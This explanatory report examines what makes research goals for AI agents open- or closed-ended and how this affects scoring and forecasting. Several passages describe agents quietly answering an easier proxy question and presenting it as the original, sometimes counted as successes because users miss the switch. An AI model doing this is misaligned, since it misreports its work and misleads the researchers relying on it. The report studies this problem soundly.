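# Open-ended and closed-ended research tasks for AI agents: what leaves a research goal undefined, and how agents come to answer an easier question

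## Research agents and the goals they are given

A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, writes and runs code, reads the results and continues over many steps with little or no human help. AI companies now use these agents every day, mostly for research on AI itself, which is done almost entirely on computers. A person usually still decides what the agent should find out. Some of these goals come with a test that shows when the work is done, but others leave open what would count as an answer, and the agent may then complete a related, easier task and report on that instead. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, attribute this risk to the lack of an objective standard of scientific value, which lets agents pursue easier questions and justify them as important.

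### How a run goes

A run starts with a written goal, sometimes no longer than a sentence. One of Du and Chung's goals is, in substance, to find out how hallucinations arise in models that interpret images and how to reduce them. The agent usually also receives materials, such as trained models to examine or a dataset, so that it does not have to build everything from scratch.

A language model only produces text. The scaffold is the software that turns this text into actions. It gives the model tools (a command line, a file editor, often a web browser), stores notes for the model to reread, and returns the result of each action so that the model can choose the next one. Many scaffolds also let the model start subagents, which are further model instances that take on parts of the job. Scaffolds differ considerably in who decides what each agent works on. In Codex Multiagent-v2, an OpenAI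 system, one root agent assigns tasks to the others. In Station, the environment that Du and Chung use, about six agents choose their own directions and publish papers for one another to read. Results therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold, and either may cause a weak result.

Three budgets limit a run: tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which providers charge for), computing time on GPUs (the chips that run the experiments), and clock time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave their agents six days, $3,000 of credit for model use, further credit for GPUs, a virtual machine and web access. That is generous for an academic experiment but ordinary inside a large laboratory. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median researcher there, ranked by agent use, was using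 more than $600 of model output a day at list prices. At that rate, $3,000 would last about five days. Researchers at the 90th percentile were using over $7,000 a day.

Budgets affect the goal as well as the cost, because they determine which experiments are possible and can end a run whether or not the agents have answered the question. A Station run, for instance, lasts 300 rounds regardless of what the agents have found.

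Within these limits, the agent works through a cycle similar to a human researcher's. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, interviewed eight AI researchers, who described their work as a cycle of hypothesis, experiments and results. Forming a hypothesis was quick, but testing it was slow. Agents have made the testing much faster, but whether they can form hypotheses well depends on the kind of goal.

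The kind of goal also affects what a system produces. Station was at first a system for tasks with an explicit metric, and its output was the algorithm with the highest score. When Du and Chung applied it to questions without a metric, they had no scores to rank results by. They had to add a final agent that gathers the findings and evidence into a report of about 8,000 words, which someone then has to read and judge.

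### Closed-ended and open-ended tasks

A closed-ended task is a research task with a test, fixed in advance, that scores any proposed result. The verifier is the program, proof checker, model or person that decides whether a result is good. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one such task. With every new release, Anthropic gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Here the verifier is a stopwatch and those checks, so people will agree on which of two submissions won.

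Most tests of research agents score them automatically, using metrics set in advance. MLE-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Kirgis and colleagues survey, consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and scores an agent by each contest's own metric. PostTrainBench asks an agent to improve small language models within a fixed time and scores the models on question-answering tests. Automatic scoring is objective, repeatable and easy to scale, but it works only for questions where someone can reduce success to metrics beforehand.

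An open-ended task is a research task with no agreed test of progress or success, so deciding what counts as an answer takes judgment. Du and Chung give an example from interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Suppose an agent has to explain a circuit, a group of connected parts inside a language model that performs some function. The agent could list every weight and computation in the circuit. The list would be accurate and complete, but researchers in the field would value it far less than an insightful account of how the circuit works. The agent can run experiments, and individual claims can be true or false, but no program measures insight, so there is no test of the result's worth.

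A task's difficulty does not determine whether it is open-ended. A mathematical conjecture may remain unresolved for a century and still be a closed-ended task, provided that the statement is precise and a proof checker can verify a proposed proof. Some open-ended questions would take a good researcher an afternoon.

### Hill-climbing on a metric

Where a verifier exists, an agent can make progress by hill-climbing. It gets a score for a candidate, such as a training program, then changes the candidate and runs the new version. If the new version scores higher, the agent adopts it; otherwise it keeps the current one. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times if the budget allows. Autoresearch, a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, works in nearly this way. An agent edits the training code of a small language model in a short loop, and each edit is judged by a fixed measure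 of training loss or efficiency. More elaborate systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, maintain many candidates at once and generate new ones from the best, but they also choose between candidates by comparing scores.

The procedure requires little judgment from the agent, because a bad idea uses up only one trial and the score immediately shows that it is bad. But the procedure uses *f* in every step and never changes it. Kirgis and colleagues name several parts of research that an agent cannot do by hill climbing, including choosing candidate hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question.

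A hypothesis has no score before anyone has tested it. The test then gives evidence about whether the hypothesis is true, but not about whether it was worth testing. Ruling out an explanation that everybody believed may matter more than confirming one that nobody doubted. To rank hypotheses by number, someone would first have to define a measure of their worth, which requires the judgment that the loop was supposed to replace.

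The decision about evidence is even further out of reach, because it amounts to choosing *f*. Suppose two researchers want to know whether a model plans ahead. One would accept a statistical trace of future moves in the model's internal activity. The other insists on changing the trace to see whether the behaviour changes with it. The researchers can use either standard to score experiments, but not to judge it against the other standard, so no number of trials under one of them will show that it was the wrong standard.

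Kirgis and colleagues add the ability to recognize that an approach has failed and that it is better to start over. Pure hill-climbing, which keeps only changes that improve the score, handles this badly even on closed-ended tasks, because a new approach nearly always scores worse at first than a failed one that has been carefully tuned.

Agents that are given a metric can still propose good hypotheses, because a language model brings ideas that blind trial and error lacks. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, several Claude agents worked in parallel on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed and tested hypotheses, shared findings and designed every experiment themselves, and they did far better than two human researchers. But humans had chosen the problem and created the scoring rubric. The score ran from the weak supervisor's own performance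 to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and a hypothesis counted as good if it raised the score. Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project, while Kirgis and colleagues list the same work among verifiable tasks. The second description fits better, because any proposed method received a score that everyone had accepted in advance.

### Another meaning of "open-ended"

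"Open-ended" has a second technical meaning, which can mislead people who read both literatures. In open-endedness research, a field with roots in artificial life and evolutionary computation, it describes a process that produces novelty without end, as biological evolution appears to do. Such a process needs no question and is never complete. A research question about a circuit is open-ended only in the sense that there is no agreed test for the answer, and one good explanation could settle it permanently. Conversely, a program might invent new puzzles forever and score every solution automatically, which would make it open-ended only in the sense of never finishing.

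### What the laboratories have automated

By late 2026, the difference between open-ended and closed-ended tasks had become important to forecasting AI progress as well as to research methods. Many forecasts of very rapid progress depend on AI systems soon doing AI research themselves, with each generation helping to build the next. Agents are already strong on closed-ended tasks, but the evidence on open-ended ones is thinner and less favourable. Expert reviewers clearly rejected both papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents produced. Forecasters therefore have to decide how far AI research can advance through closed-ended work alone.

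Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect fast gains on narrow goals such as efficiency but doubt that these will add up to explosive progress. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Making half of the work a hundred times faster would not quite double the overall speed. Anthropic accepts the law but argues that great new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5% and everything else ran a hundred times faster, the formula would give a speed-up of about 17. The disagreement is largely about how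 much of AI research is open-ended, and no one has a good measurement of that. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that handles "well-defined research tasks" under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision.

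A task can be clear and still lack a scorer, so "well-defined" is not quite the same as closed-ended. But OpenAI's supporting data lean towards tasks with a definite outcome. It reports rising success rates on tasks for which it could find a ground truth, and leaves out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which probably include many open-ended tasks. Even among successful tasks of four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a taxonomy from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because deciding on a direction may take one line of text and carrying it out may take a hundred thousand.

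Anthropic's June essay reports what sounds like a stronger result: Claude Code, the company's coding agent, succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Here "open-ended" means that the problem has no clear specification and the engineer is not sure what the answer looks like. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude had little more than some text and access to the computers. It tried one setting after another, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This is impressive work on a vague request, but whether the jobs still crashed was a natural test of success, so the task was closed-ended by the definition given earlier in this report.

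Another Claude model judged the sessions and recorded a success when the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing correction. When a question has no agreed test, the user may not notice that the agent has answered a different one. The user then won't correct it, and the session could be counted as a success.

Another measurement in the same essay comes closer to research judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real investigations in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session had ended preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, to the human's choice in 64% of cases. These moments were selected because the human had chosen poorly. At 127 others, where the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions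 won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says that large gaps persist in Claude's judgment in choosing goals. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, likewise found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it.

In September, Anthropic published an index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and none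 was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at AL5 would have to identify the problem, determine what work it requires, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. The scale measures how much a human takes part, not whether the task has a test for success, so an agent that speeds up a program and an agent that investigates why a training method works could both count as leading.

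The most recent outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents. Anthropic allowed METR to share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, saying it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain about it.

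## How to tell how open a research question is

Judging how open a task is requires examining the question itself. Open-ended tasks lack an agreed test, which may be because the central concept is undefined or because everyone understands the concept but disagrees about the evidence. A supervisor who knows which part is undefined knows where the agent will have to make its own choice, and so where it could end up answering an easier question.

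### Five things to ask

These questions apply to the whole assignment, including the materials and limits as well as the sentence that states the goal.

1. What object or concept is the question about? A particular training program is one object. "Creativity" in language models could be many things.
2. Which methods and data may the agent use? The assignment may prescribe a dataset, forbid web access or leave the whole approach to the agent.
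3. What evidence would settle the question? It could be a score, a proof, or an experiment whose possible outcomes people have agreed in advance how to read.
4. When should the work stop? A deadline ends a run, but it doesn't show that the agent has finished.
5. What makes an answer worth having? An answer may be true and well supported and still be of no use to anyone.

A part of a research question is fixed if two competent people who read the assignment separately would decide it the same way, and open if they could reasonably decide it differently. Many parts fall in between. A colleague who hasn't discussed the project can judge this better than the person who wrote the question, because authors read their own intentions into their wording.

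The number of open parts is only a rough measure of how open a question is, because some parts matter more than others. An open method matters little when the evidence that would answer the question is fixed, because researchers can tell which methods fail. An undefined concept matters more because it leaves the later parts undefined too. For example, researchers cannot decide what evidence would show that two personality traits are independent until they decide what a trait is.

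The third and fifth questions are separate questions in research, but not in a puzzle, where any solution that passes the test is the solution people wanted. Du and Chung give the example of a complete list of a circuit's weights, which is accurate but of little value.

### Recognizing a solution

The third question is the oldest. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) calls a problem well-defined if one can test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) uses a slightly looser definition, requiring only some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable.

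A test for success lets a solver recognize a solution but doesn't show how to find one. Minsky wrote that all problems with such a test are trivial in one sense, because a machine could try every possibility until one passed. But he estimated that a complete search of chess would involve about 10<sup>120</sup> move choices, which is more than any computer could ever work through.

Minsky also considered a weaker aid, a comparator that picks the better of any two attempts. A comparator alone doesn't make a problem well-defined, because it sets no goal. If its choices are transitive (whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C), they at least define progress, and one can give the machine a time limit and ask it to do its best. Most metrics in machine learning work this way. A lower training loss is better than a higher one, but no particular loss means that the research is complete, so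 the budget has to determine the answer to the fourth question. This is harmless for a scored task, since the best result so far is a legitimate answer whenever time runs out, but half an explanation may be worth nothing.

When the judges are people with different priorities, even transitivity can fail. Suppose three reviewers compare drafts A, B and C. The first cares most about soundness and ranks them A, B, C. The second cares most about novelty and ranks them B, C, A. The third cares most about clarity and ranks them C, A, B. Two reviewers then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so an agent that always moved to the draft the majority preferred would go round in a circle. Averaging numerical scores would avoid this, but someone would first have to decide how much novelty makes up for a loss of soundness, which is the fifth question again.

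### What the solver has to supply

Minsky set aside problems without a test. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI research, took them up in a paper that explains why openness comes in degrees. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, collected six requirements that people had proposed for a well structured problem:

- There is a definite criterion for testing a solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
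- The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
- It can represent the possible moves from one state to another.
- It can represent any knowledge that it might acquire about the problem.
- If the problem involves the outside world, the solver's model of how the world responds is completely accurate.
- All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

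A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of these requirements. Simon then showed that even the standard examples do not fully meet them. Proving a theorem in formal logic meets the first requirement, since a program can check the proof. But the solver may need resources that nobody listed as permitted at the start, such as an analogy with another proof or a way of reasoning about the logic from outside. In chess, the best move exists in principle, but in practice a program has to maximize an approximate evaluation of the position, and the move with the highest value may still lose the game.

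Simon called the boundary between well and ill structured problems "vague, fluid and not susceptible to formalization". It also depends on the solver's power, which affects what is practicable, so an assignment can be more open for one agent than for another. For example, if an assignment doesn't say how to measure something but the field has a standard measure, a model that knows the measure can use it at once, while a model that doesn't has to invent one.

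Simon's main example of an ill structured problem is designing a house. The client mentions the size of the family, the number of rooms and a budget. These requirements don't determine a design, and no test exists for a proposed one. The architect supplies the remaining requirements from memory and reference books. When thinking about the heating, for instance, the architect remembers to consider the indoor temperature to maintain, the coldest weather to expect and the heat that the walls will lose. Choosing a heating system is then an ordinary engineering problem with a range of right answers.

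Simon took this account from Walter Reitman, who had studied a composer writing a fugue. At the start, almost the only requirement was that the piece be a fugue. Reitman called this incompletely specified requirement an open constraint. The composer generated the other constraints while dividing the fugue into exposition, development and conclusion, and then each of these into smaller parts.

An open-ended problem is ill structured as a whole, but the smaller problems solved along the way are well structured. For example, a research agent that receives a vague question picks a dataset and a measure, then works on a precise experiment with a numerical result. Anyone who opens its log at that point sees closed-ended work, because the agent has already made the choices the question left open. The assignment, rather than the experiments, therefore shows how open the question is.

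Simon also noted that a later step may undo an earlier solution after the architect has forgotten the reasons for it, and that some suitable requirements may never come to mind. The order of work affects the result, since an architect who starts with the façade will design a different house from one who starts with the floor plan. By the same reasoning, an agent that chooses its dataset before it has defined its concept will probably end up with a concept that suits the dataset.

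### Problems with no stopping rule

Simon saw no reason to think that ill structured problems would require fundamentally new methods, because a solver with a large enough memory could keep turning them into well structured ones. In the same year, Rittel and Webber (1973) were much less optimistic about social policy. Their paper, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, contrasted the "tame" problems that science had developed to handle with "wicked" ones such as policy problems. A wicked problem has no definitive description and no stopping rule, and its solutions, unlike those of a tame problem, are better or worse rather than true or false.

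The Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* reproduces a passage explaining that a wicked problem lacks a definitive description because the information needed to understand it depends on one's idea for solving it. Research questions are often like this. A person who expects to find a model's personality in its weights needs different information from one who expects to find it in the model's response to a prompt. Each will write a different question and think it neutral.

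Research into how a network works also has no stopping rule, because an explanation can nearly always go one level deeper and nothing in the network determines which level is enough. Researchers stop when the explanation serves a purpose, or when time or money runs out.

Research questions are wicked only in some respects. An open-ended question usually contains claims that an experiment can show to be false, and an agent can repeat a failed experiment, whereas a city can't easily rebuild a motorway somewhere else. But Rittel and Webber argued that a pluralistic society has no indisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, so knowing more doesn't settle what the planner should aim for. Simon's architect could avoid this obstacle because the house has one client, who can eventually approve the design.

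For a research question, Simon's account fits the first two parts best, because an agent with broad knowledge can often supply a sensible definition and nearly always a method. The fifth part is closer to Rittel and Webber's case, because the worth of an answer depends on what other researchers want to know, and they may disagree. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

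### Five tasks compared

The table applies the five questions to tasks that people have given to agents. The first two have scores, and the other three need judgment.

| Task | Object or concept | Methods and data | Evidence | When to stop | Worth of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Fixed: training code of a small language model | Fixed: edits to that code | Fixed: training loss or efficiency | Fixed by the budget | Fixed: a better score |
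| ResearchGym, materials-science text | Fixed: 12 named language tasks | Data fixed, method open | Fixed: F1 scores | Fixed: 12 hours or $10 | Fixed: a better score than known methods |
| TabPFN detector | Fixed: an alarm with stated inputs and output | Partly fixed: access stated, approach open | Partly fixed: test data and thresholds missing | Deadline fixed, standard left to judgment | Partly fixed: must depend on this kind of model |
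| Personas | Open: "trait space" undefined | Partly fixed: change weights, not activations | Partly fixed: three required outputs, no measures | Deadline fixed, standard left to judgment | Open |
| Temporal information in RNNs | Partly fixed: networks and task given, "represent" undefined | Mostly open | Open | Run length fixed, no sign of completion | Open |

In Karpathy's autoresearch, the agent never has to decide what its edits are for.

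*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) presents a benchmark that leaves the method open. It is built from five recent conference papers, with each paper's proposed method removed and its data, existing methods and evaluation scripts kept. *ResearchGym* describes a task as a triple (*R*, *T*, *g*), where *R* is a starter code repository, *T* is a description of the goal and *g* is a grader that returns the scores. One task concerns tokenization, the step that breaks text into fragments for a language model. A tokenizer made for ordinary text may split the name of a chemical compound in unhelpful places. The agent has to find a better way to process materials-science text, and the grader measures the effect on 12 tasks, such as finding the names of entities in a passage. The grader uses F1, which combines the share of marked items that are correct with the share of correct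 items that the system marked. The task description includes a results table with blanks for the agent's method.

Garikaparthi and colleagues call the goals of their tasks "open-ended" because the agent has to choose the method, which is a real research decision. To keep that choice open, people checked that no hint of the original solution remained in the repository. But a script scores every answer, so by the definition used here, the tasks are closed-ended with an open method.

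How they chose papers also shows which questions such a benchmark leaves out. They began with 1,387 papers, used a language model and automatic filters to reduce these to 90, and selected five by hand. The filters removed surveys, theory and analysis, and the people who chose the final five required objective grading. A paper that explains how something works would probably have been excluded, because its original code has no script that scores an explanation.

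### An alarm for a model that reads tables

The third task comes from the experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions of two unpublished papers. It concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. A hospital table, for example, might have a row for each patient, columns of test results, and a final column that records whether the patient had a certain disease. Conventional software trains a new model on each table. TabPFN is a prior-fitted network (PFN), a type of network that receives general training once, in advance. The user then supplies rows with known outcomes and new rows without them, and the network predicts the missing outcomes in a single pass, without further training.

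PFNs now outperform the leading older method on standard benchmarks, and companies have begun to use them in medicine, finance and industry. Like other models, they become less accurate when new rows come from different conditions, such as another hospital with different patients, and they do so without warning. The true outcomes often arrive late or never, so users can't simply check the predictions.

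The agent had to design a detector, justify it theoretically and test it. The detector receives a PFN, a batch of reference rows with known outcomes and a batch of new rows without them. If *A*<sub>ref</sub> is the model's accuracy on the reference rows and *A*<sub>new</sub> its unknown accuracy on the new ones, the alarm should sound when

*A*<sub>ref</sub> − *A*<sub>new</sub> > *δ*,

where *δ* is the smallest drop that matters. It should stay silent when the data have changed without hurting accuracy. Many existing tests react to any change in the data, including harmless ones such as a different scale or coding, and people soon ignore an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason.

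This precise request settles the first of the five questions. The assignment also allows the agent to inspect the model's gradients and internal activity, but not the data from its general training. It gives no value for *δ* and describes the accuracy only as "materially worse". It asks for a "calibrated" alarm without giving an acceptable rate of false ones. It also doesn't name the tables on which to test the detector, or specify whether the changes in them must have occurred in real life or may be artificial. This last omission is the most serious, because a detector can do well on artificial changes and badly on real ones.

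Someone could fill all these gaps in an afternoon and have a program score every proposed detector. The task would still not be closed-ended, because the contribution also has to rest on why PFNs make the approach work. The same idea should be impossible, or strictly worse, with XGBoost (a widely used program of the older kind) or with an ordinary neural network trained for the table. PFNs do have unusual properties that an approach could use. For instance, their labelled examples are part of the input, and they can answer hundreds of trial queries quickly and with little compute.

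Suppose an agent built an excellent alarm that relied only on how confident the model was in its predictions. A hospital might be glad to have it, but it would not answer the question, because the method would work just as well with XGBoost. Trying the method on both kinds of model can test part of the condition. An expert has to judge whether the agent has found the reason for the difference and whether that reason is interesting.

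### A space of personality traits

The other question from the same experiment is whether researchers can break down, measure and control the personas of language models "as positions in a structured 'trait space'" by changing the models' weights. A persona here is a pattern of behaviour, such as a cautious or cheerful manner, that persists across conversations. It matters for safety because it can affect whether a model cheats on its tasks or takes unauthorized actions.

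The weights are the numbers that training fixes inside a model. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes from them while it processes a particular text. One way to work with weights is to train a copy of the model on cheerful text and subtract the original weights from the new ones. The difference is a direction, *d*<sub>cheerful</sub>, along which the model becomes more cheerful. Doing the same for caution gives a second direction, and one can then try to build a model with a chosen mixture of the two:

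*θ* = *θ*<sub>0</sub> + *a* · *d*<sub>cheerful</sub> + *b* · *d*<sub>cautious</sub>

Here *θ*<sub>0</sub> is the original weights, and *a* and *b* set the strength of each trait. If this worked well, a pair of numbers would describe a persona the way coordinates describe a place on a map.

The formula also shows what the question leaves undefined, including which traits should serve as the axes and how many there are. "Structured" might mean that the directions are at right angles, that changing one trait leaves the others alone, or that a few basic traits generate all the rest. The agent could measure cheerfulness by counting cheerful words or by asking another model for a rating, and the two measures may disagree. Each choice gives "trait space" a different meaning, so the result could be positive under one and negative under another.

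The context supplied with the question requires three outputs: a method that changes behaviour through the weights, evidence about whether the resulting dimensions are independent and can be combined, and at least one test on a behaviour that the agent didn't directly train. A person can check whether each is present, but the context doesn't define how much independence is enough or which behaviour would make an informative test. The preference for weights over activations is an example of what Rittel and Webber described, where an idea for solving a problem becomes part of its definition.

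The fifth question is the most open. David Africa, who co-authored the original paper and reviewed the agent's version, said that part of his paper's point was to provide a space that researchers could search and optimize over when training future personas. Neither the question nor its context mentions this purpose. They were deliberately written without hints at promising paths, which was fair for an experiment on independent research, but the agent had to guess what the answer was for.

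### How a network represents time

"How do RNNs represent temporal information?" is the shortest and least specified of the questions. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next, so that state must hold any information kept from earlier steps. Du and Chung took the question from a published paper, along with a second half on how the networks balance "spatial and temporal memory demands". They gave their agents a simple memory task and the means to train and analyse networks on it.

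In this task the network must repeat each input after a delay of *k* steps, so the correct output at time *t* is *y<sub>t</sub>* = *x*<sub>*t*−*k*</sub>. If every input has *n* features, the network has to hold about *n* × *k* values at once, or about 20 for four features and a delay of five steps. A network whose state is too small must drop either some features (the spatial demand) or some of the delay (the temporal demand).

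The agent can measure this trade-off by varying *n* and *k* and recording the errors. The first half of the question has no such measure. To "represent" an input from five steps ago might mean that a statistical method can recover the input from the network's state, that the input occupies a particular direction in the state, or that changing that direction changes what the network later recalls. The agent has to decide which of these counts, how deep the explanation should go and which networks to train. Another of Du and Chung's tasks supplied a trained network to examine.

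Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the original paper's main findings into a list of ten, and they later scored the agents' reports by how many of these appeared. The agents never saw the list, so the evidence was open for them even though it was largely fixed for the graders. A numerical score therefore does not show that the agents had a closed-ended task. The agents recovered a smaller share of the findings on this task than on the other two tasks of this type.

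### Both "open-ended" and "well-defined"

Kirgis and colleagues call the two questions open-ended throughout their paper, but when they discuss why the agents failed, they describe the goal as a NeurIPS-quality paper on a "well-defined research problem". This would be a contradiction if "well-defined" had Minsky's meaning, because no systematic test could decide whether the detector paper or the personas paper was acceptable.

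The five questions show how an assignment can be both well-defined and open-ended. It can specify the object, the permitted access, the required outputs and the deadline, as the detector assignment does in detail, and still leave open what evidence would settle the matter and what the result would be worth. The personas assignment is less clearly well-defined, because it lists what the agent must produce but doesn't define its central concept.

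The conference standard adds structure but doesn't close these gaps. The agents knew that reviewers would rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and the whole paper from 1 to 6. These ratings are numerical, but they still depend on someone's judgment of the work. The assignment also required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing. The only permitted answer to the fourth question was therefore to stop with a finished paper.

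## Setting a fixed metric in place of the question

People often settle the open parts of a question before the agent starts by giving the agent a metric to improve. A researcher who wants to know how to make a language model more honest might ask an agent to raise the model's scores on four public honesty tests. Raising these scores is a proxy task, a task that is easier to carry out or score and is done in place of the one someone cares about. Proxy tasks are a normal part of research, but substitution happens when someone presents the result of one as an answer to the original question. Agents sometimes do this on their own during a run, but with a fixed metric, the person who writes the assignment starts the substitution by choosing the proxy.

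### The loop in autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch shows how work proceeds once there is a number to improve. The broad question is how to train a better small language model. Karpathy narrowed it by fixing the data, the evaluation code and the length of every training run. He put the model and its training procedure in one file of about 630 lines, which the agent may edit freely. A person writes the agent's instructions in another file, in plain English. Data Science Dojo, a company that teaches data science, describes each round of the loop as follows:

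1. The agent reads the instructions and the whole training file.
2. It decides on a change, such as a different learning rate, and edits the file.
3. It trains the model for five minutes and sends the output to a log.
4. It reads two numbers from the log, the model's score and the peak memory use.
5. If the score has improved, the agent saves the new version as the starting point for the next round. Otherwise it restores the old one.

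At this pace the agent completes about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight, according to the website Garry's List.

The score is the number of bits per byte that the model needs to encode text outside its training data, and lower is better. A model that gives high probability to the words that actually come next needs fewer bits. If *L* is the average loss per token, in natural-logarithm units, and *n* is the average number of bytes in a token, then

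bits per byte = *L* / (*n* ln 2).

A model with a loss of 2.8 on four-byte tokens and a model with a loss of 2.1 on three-byte tokens both score about 1.01 bits per byte. Comparing the losses directly would make the second model look better, although the two predict the text equally well. Bits per byte therefore allows a fair comparison between models with different vocabularies.

The five-minute limit also makes runs comparable, but it changes the question to which training setup does best in five minutes on one particular machine. A larger model might score better after a week of training but worse after five minutes, because it gets through less text in that time. The agent would discard it, and the log would not show that it could do better with longer training. Small differences in score can also come from random variation between runs, so an agent that keeps every improvement over a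 hundred trials will keep some that are due to chance. A researcher can find these by repeating the best runs with different random starting values, and can test the effect of the time limit by training the final version for longer.

### Scores that measure a gap

Questions about a model's behaviour rarely have a natural unit like bits per byte, so researchers often measure how much of a gap a method closes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, did this for ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and deception, in which a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. The broad question was how to train each failure out of a model, but the agents' task was to raise the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks for that failure.

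The measure was "safety headroom closed". For each benchmark *b*,

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is the best possible one. A model that starts at 60 out of 100 and reaches 90 has closed (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap. A model that rises from 96 to 99 has also closed 0.75 of its gap, so the figure doesn't show how serious the problem was at the start.

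Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, the combined score is zero, so an agent can't make up for a neglected benchmark by doing very well on the others.

The trained model also had to keep its general abilities. A separate program rejected a method if the trained model's whole 95% confidence interval lay below the base model's for general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. A moderate loss in these areas could therefore pass, as could the loss of any other ability.

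Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with a weak supervisor and a stronger model, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a similar measure, "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (student's full ability − weak teacher).

If the teacher answered 60% of questions correctly and the student could reach 80% with perfect supervision, a PGR of 0.5 would mean that the student reached 70%. The news site The Decoder explains that the setup represents a future in which humans have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. But calculating a PGR requires correct answers to measure the student's full ability, and in that future people may not have them for the tasks that matter most. Researchers can use the metric to compare methods on today's problems, but they have to infer from other evidence how reliable those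 methods are on problems that nobody can check.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on a broader engineering task: post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small base model, one H100 GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark. It has web access but no starter code or data, and may choose any training method. A full evaluation pairs each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and medical advice.

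The overall score is a weighted average in which each benchmark's weight is inversely proportional to the gap between the base models and the official versions that their developers trained as assistants. Subtracting the base models' weighted average from the agent's, then dividing by the difference between the official and base models' weighted averages, therefore gives the mean share of the gap that the agent closed. This resembles headroom closed, but a score of 1 means matching the official models, so an agent can score above 1. It is also an arithmetic mean, so a very good result on one benchmark can make up for a poor one on another.

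### What the agents achieved

For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues ran five agents in parallel, all based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read a survey of earlier work prepared by other agents, then proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After another model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and sent it for scoring. The agents could read one another's results on a forum and a leaderboard. They continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising, and usually tried 150 to 220 methods per failure.

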